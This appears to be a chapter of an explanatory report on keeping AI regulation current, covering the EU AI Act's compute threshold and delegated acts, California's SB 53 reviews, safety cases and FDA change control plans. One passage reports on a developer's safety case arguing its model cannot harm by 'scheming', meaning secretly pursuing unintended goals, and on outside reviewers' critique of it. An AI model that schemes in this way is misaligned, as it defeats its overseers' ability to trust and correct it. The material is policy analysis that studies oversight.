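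American workplace law takes the second route. Besides its specific limits, OSHA enforces a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In *UAW v. General Dynamics* (1987), a federal appeals court considered an employer that had followed the specific standard for a solvent. It held that an employer who knows a standard is inadequate to protect its workers must do more than the standard requires. Because the rule depends on what employers know, it is fair to them but hard to enforce, and it gives careless employers an incentive not to check whether a standard is adequate.

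The reference in the chatbot rule could combine these elements:

> 1. The company must protect users from dangerous help at least as well as the best methods that have been shown to work in comparable products.
> 2. A company that follows the edition of Standard S most recently approved by the Testing Office is presumed to comply. The Office publishes the full text free of charge. A new edition takes effect six months after approval.
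> 3. The presumption ends three years after the Office approved the edition, even if there is no newer one.
> 4. The presumption does not protect a company that knows of a serious danger the edition does not address.

Paragraph 1 uses the middle German level, which requires more than common practice but not the impossible. Approval by the Office keeps a private committee from changing the law alone, and the six months give companies time to adapt. When standards ran late under the AI Act, companies' duties were postponed. Under paragraph 3, the duty would continue during a delay, and companies would lose their easiest way to prove compliance. Companies whose staff sit on the committee would therefore want it to finish on time.

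If the presumption expired, small companies that had no part in the delay would suffer most, so the Office should be able to extend an edition once, for a year, if it finds that the edition still reflects good practice. Judging by the AI Act's first standard, even four years is a short time for a standards committee, so work on each new edition would have to begin almost as soon as the Office approved the last one.

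## Powers to amend a requirement after it is adopted

The Testing Office in the redrafted chatbot rule can approve a new edition of Standard S by itself, but the rule lets only the legislature change the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The EU AI Act is more flexible, with fourteen provisions that let the European Commission change or add to parts of the Act. California considered a similar power for its own AI law but chose a weaker procedure.

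### How a delegated act becomes law

A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. An implementing act leaves the law unchanged and sets uniform rules for applying it, such as the procedure for a fine. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that a committee of member-state representatives takes part in implementing acts, while for delegated acts the Commission only has to consult national experts. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each block a delegated act.

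Suppose the Commission wanted to raise the threshold for the most advanced models to $10^{26}$ FLOP:

1. The AI Office gathers evidence, such as how many models the present figure covers and what tests of them have found.
2. The Commission writes a draft and consults experts from the member states, who advise but don't vote. It normally also invites public comments for four weeks.
3. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council.
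4. Each has three months to object, and under *Article 97* of the AI Act either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can rewrite the text.
5. If neither objects, the act appears in the Official Journal and takes effect.

Objections are rare, but the Council rejected a delegated act in July 2019. The Commission had adopted the act that March to govern how vehicles communicate with each other and with the road, and many governments thought it favoured a Wi-Fi-based system over mobile networks.

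The EU's treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a subject for the legislature. The Court of Justice explained the term in a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had used a power in the border code to adopt rules on when guards could stop, search and seize ships. The court annulled the rules because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

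On that reasoning, the Commission can change the figure of $10^{25}$, but it couldn't abolish the duty to evaluate the models above it. It is less clear whether it could stop using computation as a measure altogether. The Act lets it amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators", and the Commission said in a March 2025 document that it might introduce additional thresholds. Adding a measure therefore looks easier than removing one. That could matter, since the United States kept raising its export limit for computers for years after officials had called the metric itself outdated.

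### The powers in the AI Act

The table lists the Commission's main powers.

| Provision | What the Commission can change | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | The list of high-risk uses in Annex III | A new use must fall within one of the eight areas already listed and be at least as risky as the uses there |
| Article 6 | The exceptions for systems that fall under a listed use but pose little risk | Overall protection must not fall |
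| Article 51 | The $10^{25}$ threshold, with its benchmarks and indicators | The change must be necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| Article 52 | The criteria for designating a model individually | The change must specify or update the criteria already in Annex XIII |
| Articles 11 and 53 | The annexes on technical documentation | The change must reflect technical or technological developments |
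| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Which duties the Act limits where product law already gives equal protection | Overall protection must not fall |

Under Article 7, if employers start using AI in a new way to manage staff, the Commission can add that use because employment is a listed area. But only the legislature can act on a danger that appears in an area it never listed.

The power in Article 2(13) is meant to reduce duplication. For example, if medical device law already requires a manufacturer to manage a certain risk, the Commission can relieve the manufacturer of the corresponding duty under the AI Act. The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and duties this covers. It also lets the Commission update the codes that describe which types of AI system an assessment body can examine.

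There is no sign that the Commission had used any of these powers by autumn 2026. Its consolidated text of 27 July labels the changes that the legislature made that month, and Article 51 still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February set out the Commission's plans for the year. The top priority was an implementing act on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A review of the threshold was also a priority, but the criteria for systemic risk were to be set aside.

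### Attempts to update the threshold

Article 51 says that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary". In March 2025 the Commission wrote that it "may update" the threshold, but its later *General FAQ* says that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". Under either wording, the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The debate began in earnest after DeepSeek released a capable and relatively cheap model in January 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, suggested that the threshold would cover large numbers of models. The law firm Pinsent Masons said that raising the threshold would fit the EU's new effort to reduce regulatory burdens, while lowering it would account for developers like DeepSeek doing more with less computation.

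By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law, and planned to brief the member states on 18 September. The study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's own research centre recommended a threshold of $10^{26}$ that year.

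*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold in April 2026. The legislature amended the Act in July but did not change the threshold. It was $10^{25}$ when enforcement began on 2 August, and nothing suggests that it has changed since.

If the computation used to train leading models kept growing fivefold a year, it grew about ninefold between Bertuzzi's first report and early December 2026. Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would now do little more than return it to where it stood relative to leading models in mid-2025.

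### Reasons to leave it alone

The Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes one model at a time. ESM3, a protein model, was trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs, without changing the threshold for other models.

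A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the European Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the company. The Commission says that if it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, including the time the company spent arguing.

However, making decisions individually takes staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. One projection is that 77 models will exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2026. Many of those will be old, unavailable in the EU or closely related to one another, but staff could still have to read a notification or answer an argument about each one.

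Raising the figure would also exempt some capable models. Like France and Germany, Novelli and colleagues call the threshold outdated, but their reason is that smaller models can now do more. Erben and colleagues accept this but would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower figure would also cover many old models. Keeping the figure at $10^{25}$ avoids both problems but means a longer list.

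The Commission might also reasonably wait for evidence before raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues say that if evaluations of covered models consistently find little risk, the threshold is probably too low. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, so few findings can exist yet. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the Commission raised the threshold before then, some of those models would escape the extra duties before anyone had enforced them. Erben and colleagues would probably welcome that, since they doubt that older models pose systemic risks, but the Commission would lose the chance to check whether they do.

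Companies benefit from a stable figure too. Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. They warn that developers might time their models or disclosures to suit a fixed review date. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could build expertise and spot trends between reviews. But they concede that this would give companies less certainty than fixed review dates and would be open to similar manipulation.

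Together these arguments make a reasonable case for keeping $10^{25}$ for now. They are weakest on workload, a problem that grows every month. But under Article 51, the Commission can leave the threshold unchanged without announcing a decision or giving reasons.

### California's yearly recommendations

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of this power among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology annually reviews the definitions that set the computation and revenue thresholds and recommends changes to the legislature.

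The California Department of Technology must take five matters into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law (it must follow a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53);
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it;
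- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A computation threshold is simple and gives early warning, but it is hard for outsiders to verify now that many developers no longer publish the details. None of the five criteria covers how dangerous the models above and below the threshold are. The department can raise the subject because it must also consider recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but the listed criteria favour a number that is easy to apply.

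The first report is due by 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's official register of agency reports, listed no reports in August 2026. The department accepted public input until 1 June.

Even a prompt report can't change the law quickly. California's legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor sign it, and ordinary bills take effect on the following 1 January. A recommendation in the first report would normally apply from January 2028, nineteen months after the public input closed. If training computation at the frontier grew fivefold a year, it would increase about thirteenfold in that time.

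An EU delegated act becomes law unless legislators object, while a recommendation in California leaves the old definition in place unless legislators act on it. California's procedure therefore gives elected politicians more control. One advantage it has over the EU's is that the department must report every year, even if it thinks no change is necessary.

### A survey of European experts

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked specialists what would keep the AI Act up to date. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreement about policy as well as agreement. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Of these, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, and only 12 took part in both.

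In the second round, 18 people rated six factors from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The average scores below come from the published totals.

| Factor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 4.4 |
| Updates through implementing and delegated acts | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI systems | 3.6 |
| The risk-based approach | 3.6 |
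| Standards developed with industry | 3.6 |
| Regulatory sandboxes and test-beds | 3.4 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that keeping the law current will depend more on enforcement than on the law's technical details. Support for resources is fairly clear, because 12 of the 18 participants gave it the highest score. Delegated acts lead a neutral definition by only six points in total, which is much less secure, since two people changing their scores from 5 to 2 would erase the lead. Only one person from industry took part in that round.

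The survey also took place before the Act entered into force, so respondents could only say what they expected. One was hopeful because the Act includes instruments for change, but added that "in the past, updates have been slow".

### Review, sunset and transitional clauses

A review clause obliges someone to look at a requirement again. The European Commission says that it must check each year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changes, and that it reports regularly to Parliament and the Council on the AI Act as a whole. California's requirement for an annual report is also a review clause. Such clauses take little effort and give legislators information, but the requirement stays the same if nobody acts on the review.

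A sunset clause makes a provision lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Congress attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed them repeatedly and then let three lapse in March 2020. Sunset clauses suit surveillance powers better than safety duties, because the public loses protection when a safety duty lapses. The same limitation applies to Paul Ohm's argument for wording that goes out of date.

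The nearest thing to a sunset clause in the AI Act is the time limit on the Commission's delegated powers. The European Union's *Chapter XI*, the Act's chapter on delegation, grants most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024 and the two new ones for five years from 27 July 2026. The Commission must report on the powers at least nine months before each period ends. They then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end.

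If either did object in 2029, the threshold would stay at whatever figure it had reached, and only the legislature could change it. Putting an expiry date on the power to update a number therefore does nothing to keep the number from going out of date. A legislature that wants to prevent that would do better to put the expiry date on the number itself, with a fallback figure ready.

Transitional clauses determine how a law applies to products already on the market. The AI Act's bans apply to every system, whenever it went on sale. Older general-purpose models get two years to comply. Most older high-risk systems stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded*, a legal briefing on the 2026 amendment, calls this exemption crucial.

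The two-year rule suits a fast-changing technology better than the open-ended exemption, which gives companies a reason to leave old systems unimproved. Under the two-year rule, companies have time to adapt or retire an old model, and then the same requirement applies to everyone.

An amendment may need its own transitional rule. Suppose the Commission adds a use to Annex III in 2030. A system for that use that went on sale in 2029 would have done so after the general cut-off in December 2027, so the full duties would appear to apply to it as soon as the amendment took effect. The Commission could avoid this by delaying the amendment's effect for a year, or by giving existing systems a fixed time to comply.

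### Why powers go unused

Updating a threshold requires the same specialists who evaluate models and read companies' reports, and in 2026 the Commission prioritized enforcement. That was probably right, because a perfect threshold does little good if nobody checks the models above it.

The Commission can also act more quickly by issuing guidelines. Under these, a model trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose, and a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission settled both figures after a month of public consultation, and Parliament and the Council had no right to veto them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies will plan around those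 figures.

Lawsuits are another deterrent. Novelli and colleagues expect disputes over which models count as posing systemic risk, like the challenges Zalando and Amazon brought when the Commission classed them as very large online platforms. They worry that rich companies could use litigation to delay stricter rules. The danger is real but limited, because a duty stays in force during a case in the EU's courts unless the judges suspend it, and the General Court dismissed both companies' challenges in 2025. Fear of litigation is also a better explanation for refusing to lower the threshold than for refusing to raise it, since companies freed from the rules by a higher threshold would have no reason to sue.

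Politics explains more of the reluctance to raise the figure. France and Germany are asking for relief for their own companies, so even a technically sound increase could look like a favour to them. A company that has already paid for evaluations and security may also prefer a figure it knows, particularly if a higher one would free its smaller rivals from the same costs.

Delay can be easier when a law sets no deadline for using a power. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can then decide when to act and so arrange its own agenda. The AI Act sets a deadline for limiting overlap with product law but none for updating the threshold.

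A deadline gives others something to enforce if the regulator doesn't act. A 2012 EU law on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect sprays, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, arguing that it needed to finish an impact assessment. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the General Court held that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, nearly four years late. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have a harder case, because it would first have to prove that a change was "necessary".

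The chatbot rule could include an updating power with a date:

> 1. By 1 March each year, the Testing Office must propose a new computation threshold or publish its reasons for keeping the current one. It must also report how many chatbots the threshold covers and the results of testing them.
> 2. A new threshold takes effect three months after the proposal unless the legislature rejects it. Companies it newly covers then have six months to comply.
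> 3. If the Office misses the deadline, the current threshold stays in force, and any company or consumer organisation may ask a court to order a decision within 60 days.
> 4. The Office may propose a change at any other time if new evidence shows a serious danger.

Under paragraph 3, the public still has protection and companies still have a figure to work with when a decision is late. The court can order the Office to decide but can't choose the figure itself, because judges lack the expertise. The Office could still publish much the same reasons every year. Paragraph 1 makes that harder by requiring test results, but the Office will have useful results only if the legislature pays for enough people to run the tests.

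## Safety cases and approvals that allow for later changes

Even if a rule stays current, the systems it covers keep changing after approval. A chatbot that passes the Testing Office's test in March may run on a different model by May. Some regulators therefore require the developer to keep an up-to-date argument that its system is safe. Others approve a set of future changes together with the product.

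### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write them since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an AI agent on its website. The top claim of its safety case is that the agent is safe enough to answer customers' questions about medicines. Three sub-claims support it:

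| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers | Pharmacists found 4 dangerous answers in a test of 10,000 questions | The test questions resemble what customers ask |
| It can't change anyone's prescription | Its account can read records but not edit them | It has no other tools |
| Outsiders can't use it to obtain customers' records | Security specialists tried for two weeks and failed | Real attackers are no more capable than the specialists |

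If the pharmacy replaces the model, the first sub-claim loses its evidence, because the 10,000 answers came from the old model. The sub-claim may still be true, but nobody knows. If the pharmacy then lets the agent reorder medicines, the second sub-claim is false.

The case can also become outdated while the model and its tools stay the same. Nurses in care homes might start asking about patients who take ten medicines at once. The test result would still be accurate, but the test questions would no longer resemble real use, so the assumption that connected the result to the sub-claim would be false. Attackers might also get better AI tools. The specialists' report would then describe a weaker attack than the pharmacy now faces, and it would no longer support the third sub-claim.

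The pharmacy will know when it has installed a new tool, and it will know about a new model if its supplier mentions the change. It will learn about new users and stronger attackers only if it looks for them.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Google argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to do this. It used tests to argue that Gemini did not have both.

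*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders that took about four person-months. The reviewers found the case unusually explicit about its own structure. But it left unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and safeguards, so a reader can't tell whether a new tool would invalidate the case. It also didn't specify how long it was valid. Google assumed in its documentation that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, any model developed before the next regular test would too. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers objected that Google was trying to improve some of them because they make a product more useful. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

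The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing to hide anything. The objection is valid but limited, because a saboteur who must prepare for weeks unnoticed needs more stealth than someone who makes a single mistake. If the reviewers are right, new test results would not fix the safety case, because the flaw is in its reasoning.

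### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the British military patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the official review and published it in October 2009.

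The Nimrod already had a safety case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

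He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look hard for hazards. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards on its list "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and the ministry's team accepted the work. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Royal Air Force had added in-flight refuelling equipment long after the original design. XV230 caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air.

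Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80 of them, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*). He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, which are that a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He included "home-grown" because the Nimrod safety case had been outsourced, which had produced a great deal of paperwork that described the aircraft as safe.

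Safety cases are harder to keep short for AI. A developer that releases a new version every month needs records of which test result belongs to which version, and these records grow quickly. The developer could have software keep them and limit the argument to a few pages that an engineer will actually read. But a shorter case won't help if its writers are already sure that the model is safe.

### Tying claims to measurements

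A traditional safety case is written to persuade someone to approve a system before it enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the accompanying attitude that if you have to update the argument after the system starts operating, it was invalid to begin with. That attitude is healthy for an aircraft part, but when a system's users and attackers keep changing, it gives the developer a reason not to reopen the case.

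Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed an alternative, using an example from aviation. Their method is a cycle with four steps:

1. Identify the points where the case is least certain, and choose something to measure at each.
2. Monitor those quantities while the system runs.
3. Analyse whether the measurements still support the claims, and adjust confidence in each claim.
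4. Respond according to rules set in advance, for example by assigning an engineer to re-examine every claim that depends on a failed assumption.

Engineers call such a measurement a safety performance indicator. The pharmacy could have its pharmacists check 2,500 randomly chosen answers each week, which is about a full-time job at one minute per answer. If the agent gives dangerous advice at the same rate as in the original test, the pharmacists should find one dangerous answer a week on average. If finding five or more in a week triggered a review, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in five years.

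The same indicator is slow to detect a small deterioration. If the rate of dangerous advice rises to 1 in 1,000, the limit in the safety case, the pharmacists will find five or more cases in only about 11 per cent of weeks. If the pharmacy replaces the model every four weeks, it has only a 37 per cent chance of detecting the problem before the replacement. If the rate is twice the limit, the chance is 96 per cent. Indicators can therefore detect a serious failure in a frequently updated system, but they can't replace testing each version before release.

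*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, left for further research the question of when and how developers should update a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for systems that change often. Each claim applies to a particular version of the system. When developers update it, they argue that the new version is at least as safe as the last and that they can undo the update if it goes wrong. Between updates, they track indicators with alert thresholds.

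Engineers have tried parts of this in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. In American radiology, the Assess-AI programme monitors imaging AI at several healthcare facilities, and specialists follow up on problems. Other researchers have connected monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions prompts a new safety evaluation. These projects show that such methods can work in narrow systems with measurable failures. They provide much less evidence about whether a monitor would detect that a general-purpose model had become dangerous in a way nobody had thought to measure.

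### When a developer must update its model report

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a model report for each of their most advanced models, in addition to their general safety framework. The report is close to a safety case, though the Code doesn't call it one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The outside reviewers found that Google's case lacked such a list.

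A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The examples cover each kind of change in the pharmacy's case: new capabilities or tools, new uses, serious incidents and near misses, and better ways of testing. The time limit for the update depends on the cause.

| Event | When the developer must act |
|---|---|
| It makes a deliberate change that requires an update | It must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change |
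| It learns of another reason for an update, such as an incident | "Within a reasonable amount of time" |
| Nothing has triggered an update, but the model is among its most capable | At least every six months |
| It has confirmed an update | It must give the AI Office access within five business days |

A developer can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed. The AI Office can also let a developer that acts in good faith send a report up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer supplies an interim version containing the main justification.

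The rule on deliberate changes is well drafted, because developers must assess a change while they can still hold back the release. They need not repeat the parts of an old assessment that still apply. The weak point is the word "materially", since developers make the first judgement about whether a change is large enough to count. The six-month report limits the damage from a run of small changes that a developer considers immaterial, but six months is still a long time, because AI time horizons roughly triple in that period at the current pace.

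### Driverless vehicles

Some regulators have made the safety case a condition of approval. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and record safety data that officials can examine.

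The package contains two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. The first is numbered 185 and covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, also requires a comprehensive safety case, reports after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

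UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. That seems too early for Regulation 185, because the treaty behind it gives governments six months to object after they receive formal notice. Early 2027 is more likely.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This avoids the problem with the American headlamp standard, which fixed beam patterns that later lamps didn't match. But an approval authority must now be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one, and New Zealand's councils couldn't make that kind of judgment about new kinds of wall. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists the provisions on safety cases and monitoring among those the drafting group may need to amend or improve.

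### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that approves each version of a product separately soon builds up a backlog. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For an AI device that improves with new data, this could mean an application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists changes the maker can make later without applying again.

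The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides the plan into three parts. Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how these parts work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's first update. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

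1. *Description of modifications.* The maker lists a small number of specific changes that it can test. It says how often it will make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. Version 1 of Fibresolve used only the scan. Version 2 added a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.
2. *Modification protocol.* The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It sets the pass mark in advance. For Fibresolve, the plan allowed version 2 to be at most 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at detecting the disease and at ruling it out.
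3. *Impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. One risk for Fibresolve was that some patients have no lung-capacity result, so version 1 remains as a fallback for them.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a later change fits the description and passes the test, the maker records it and releases it. If the change fails the test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must not release it. A maker that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application, and a maker can't use a plan to give a device a new intended use.

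IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 and version 2 detected 37. Among the other 217 patients, version 1 correctly ruled out the disease in 188 and version 2 in 191. Differences this small could be due to chance, but IMVARIA only had to show that version 2 was not much worse, and it clearly did. The statistical range for the change in detection was from 1.2 percentage points worse to 9.1 percentage points better.

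The 10-point margin is generous for a device that detects 41 per cent of cases, because a new version could miss almost a quarter of those and still be within it. Small losses could also add up if the maker compared each update only with the previous one. A device that lost 5 points in each of three updates would fall from 41 per cent to 26. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the last version and the original. Fibresolve's plan also set fixed minimums for both measures.

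Few makers of AI medical devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of the plans lacked at least one recommended element in their public description. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent. The studies used different samples, but in both, at least five in six devices had no plan.

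Dabek and colleagues say the barriers have not been identified. One likely barrier is that the maker must know what it will want to change before it has sold the device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem with a European proposal for similar plans, and adds that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes. It also reports that the cost of a new assessment leads many manufacturers in Europe to sell a model that never changes. A static model is easier to approve, but it becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

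### Substantial modification and the one-third guideline

The EU AI Act has its own version of the change control plan. A change that the provider defined during the first assessment is not a "substantial modification" and doesn't require a new assessment. The provider must describe such changes in the technical documentation, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

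The American plan is stricter because the FDA expects specific changes with pass marks and reads the plan before approving the device. Under the AI Act, the providers of most systems on the Annex III list assess themselves, so nobody outside the company has to read the description before the system goes on sale. A provider could write that its hiring tool "will be retrained periodically to improve performance" and argue that this covers almost any change. An authority might reject that argument, but probably only after a complaint. The Commission could fix much of this with guidance that requires a description, a test and a pass mark for each planned change.

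Under the Commission's guideline, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1, a third is roughly $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A company could therefore use $10^{25}$ FLOP to modify it, which is the Act's threshold for the most advanced models, without becoming its provider.

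A one-third threshold is easy to calculate if the company knows the original figure, and it spares thousands of small firms that adapt a model for their own customers. But it measures the computation used to change a model rather than the resulting change in capability. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 used an estimated 20 per cent of the total computation, or about a quarter of the amount used before it. If an outside company had done the same work on DeepSeek's earlier model, it would have stayed below the threshold, even though R1 was the model that drew worldwide attention. A company can also remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computation.

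The guideline doesn't decide when an original developer must reassess its own model, for which it remains responsible throughout.

### A model that changes every four weeks

A developer that updates its model every four weeks makes 13 changes a year, and each of these rules has trouble with that pace.

Under a change control plan, repeated testing makes it more likely that a version that is too weak will pass. Suppose each such version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the usual statistical allowance. If the developer tries 13 of them in a year, there is about a 49 per cent chance that at least one passes. Using the same patients or questions every time makes this worse, because the developer gradually learns what does well on them. Frequent updates therefore need new test items and a stricter pass mark for each version, and both cost money.

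The AI Act is hard to apply when small changes accumulate. If each update raises a hiring tool's error rate by 5 per cent of its current level, no single change looks substantial, but after 13 updates the rate has nearly doubled. A provider that compares each version only with its predecessor will never see that a new assessment is due. If it instead compares each version with the one it originally assessed, and treats a 20 per cent rise as substantial, it will reach that threshold at the fourth update. Agents can also drift between updates, and Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Office had published no guidance on this by early 2026.

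The one-third guideline has a similar gap. A company that makes four modifications, each using 10 per cent of the original computation, has used 40 per cent in total. The authorities should add the modifications together, because otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by dividing its work.

The pharmacy's regulator could sort changes by which part of the safety case they affect:

- The pharmacy may install a retrained model if it passes a test with new questions and does no worse than the originally approved version, within a margin set in advance.
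- It must apply again before it gives the agent a tool that can alter records, or offers it to a group of users the tests did not cover.
- It must repeat the security test every six months, even if it has changed nothing.
- If an indicator reaches its trigger, it must return to the last version that passed until it has found the cause.

Under these rules, the pharmacy could make routine updates in days, and the regulator would spend its time on changes that invalidate the safety argument. The last rule works only if the old version is still available. If the pharmacy rents its model, the supplier may have already retired that version, and the pharmacy would then have to switch the agent off.

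## What past government technology purchases show

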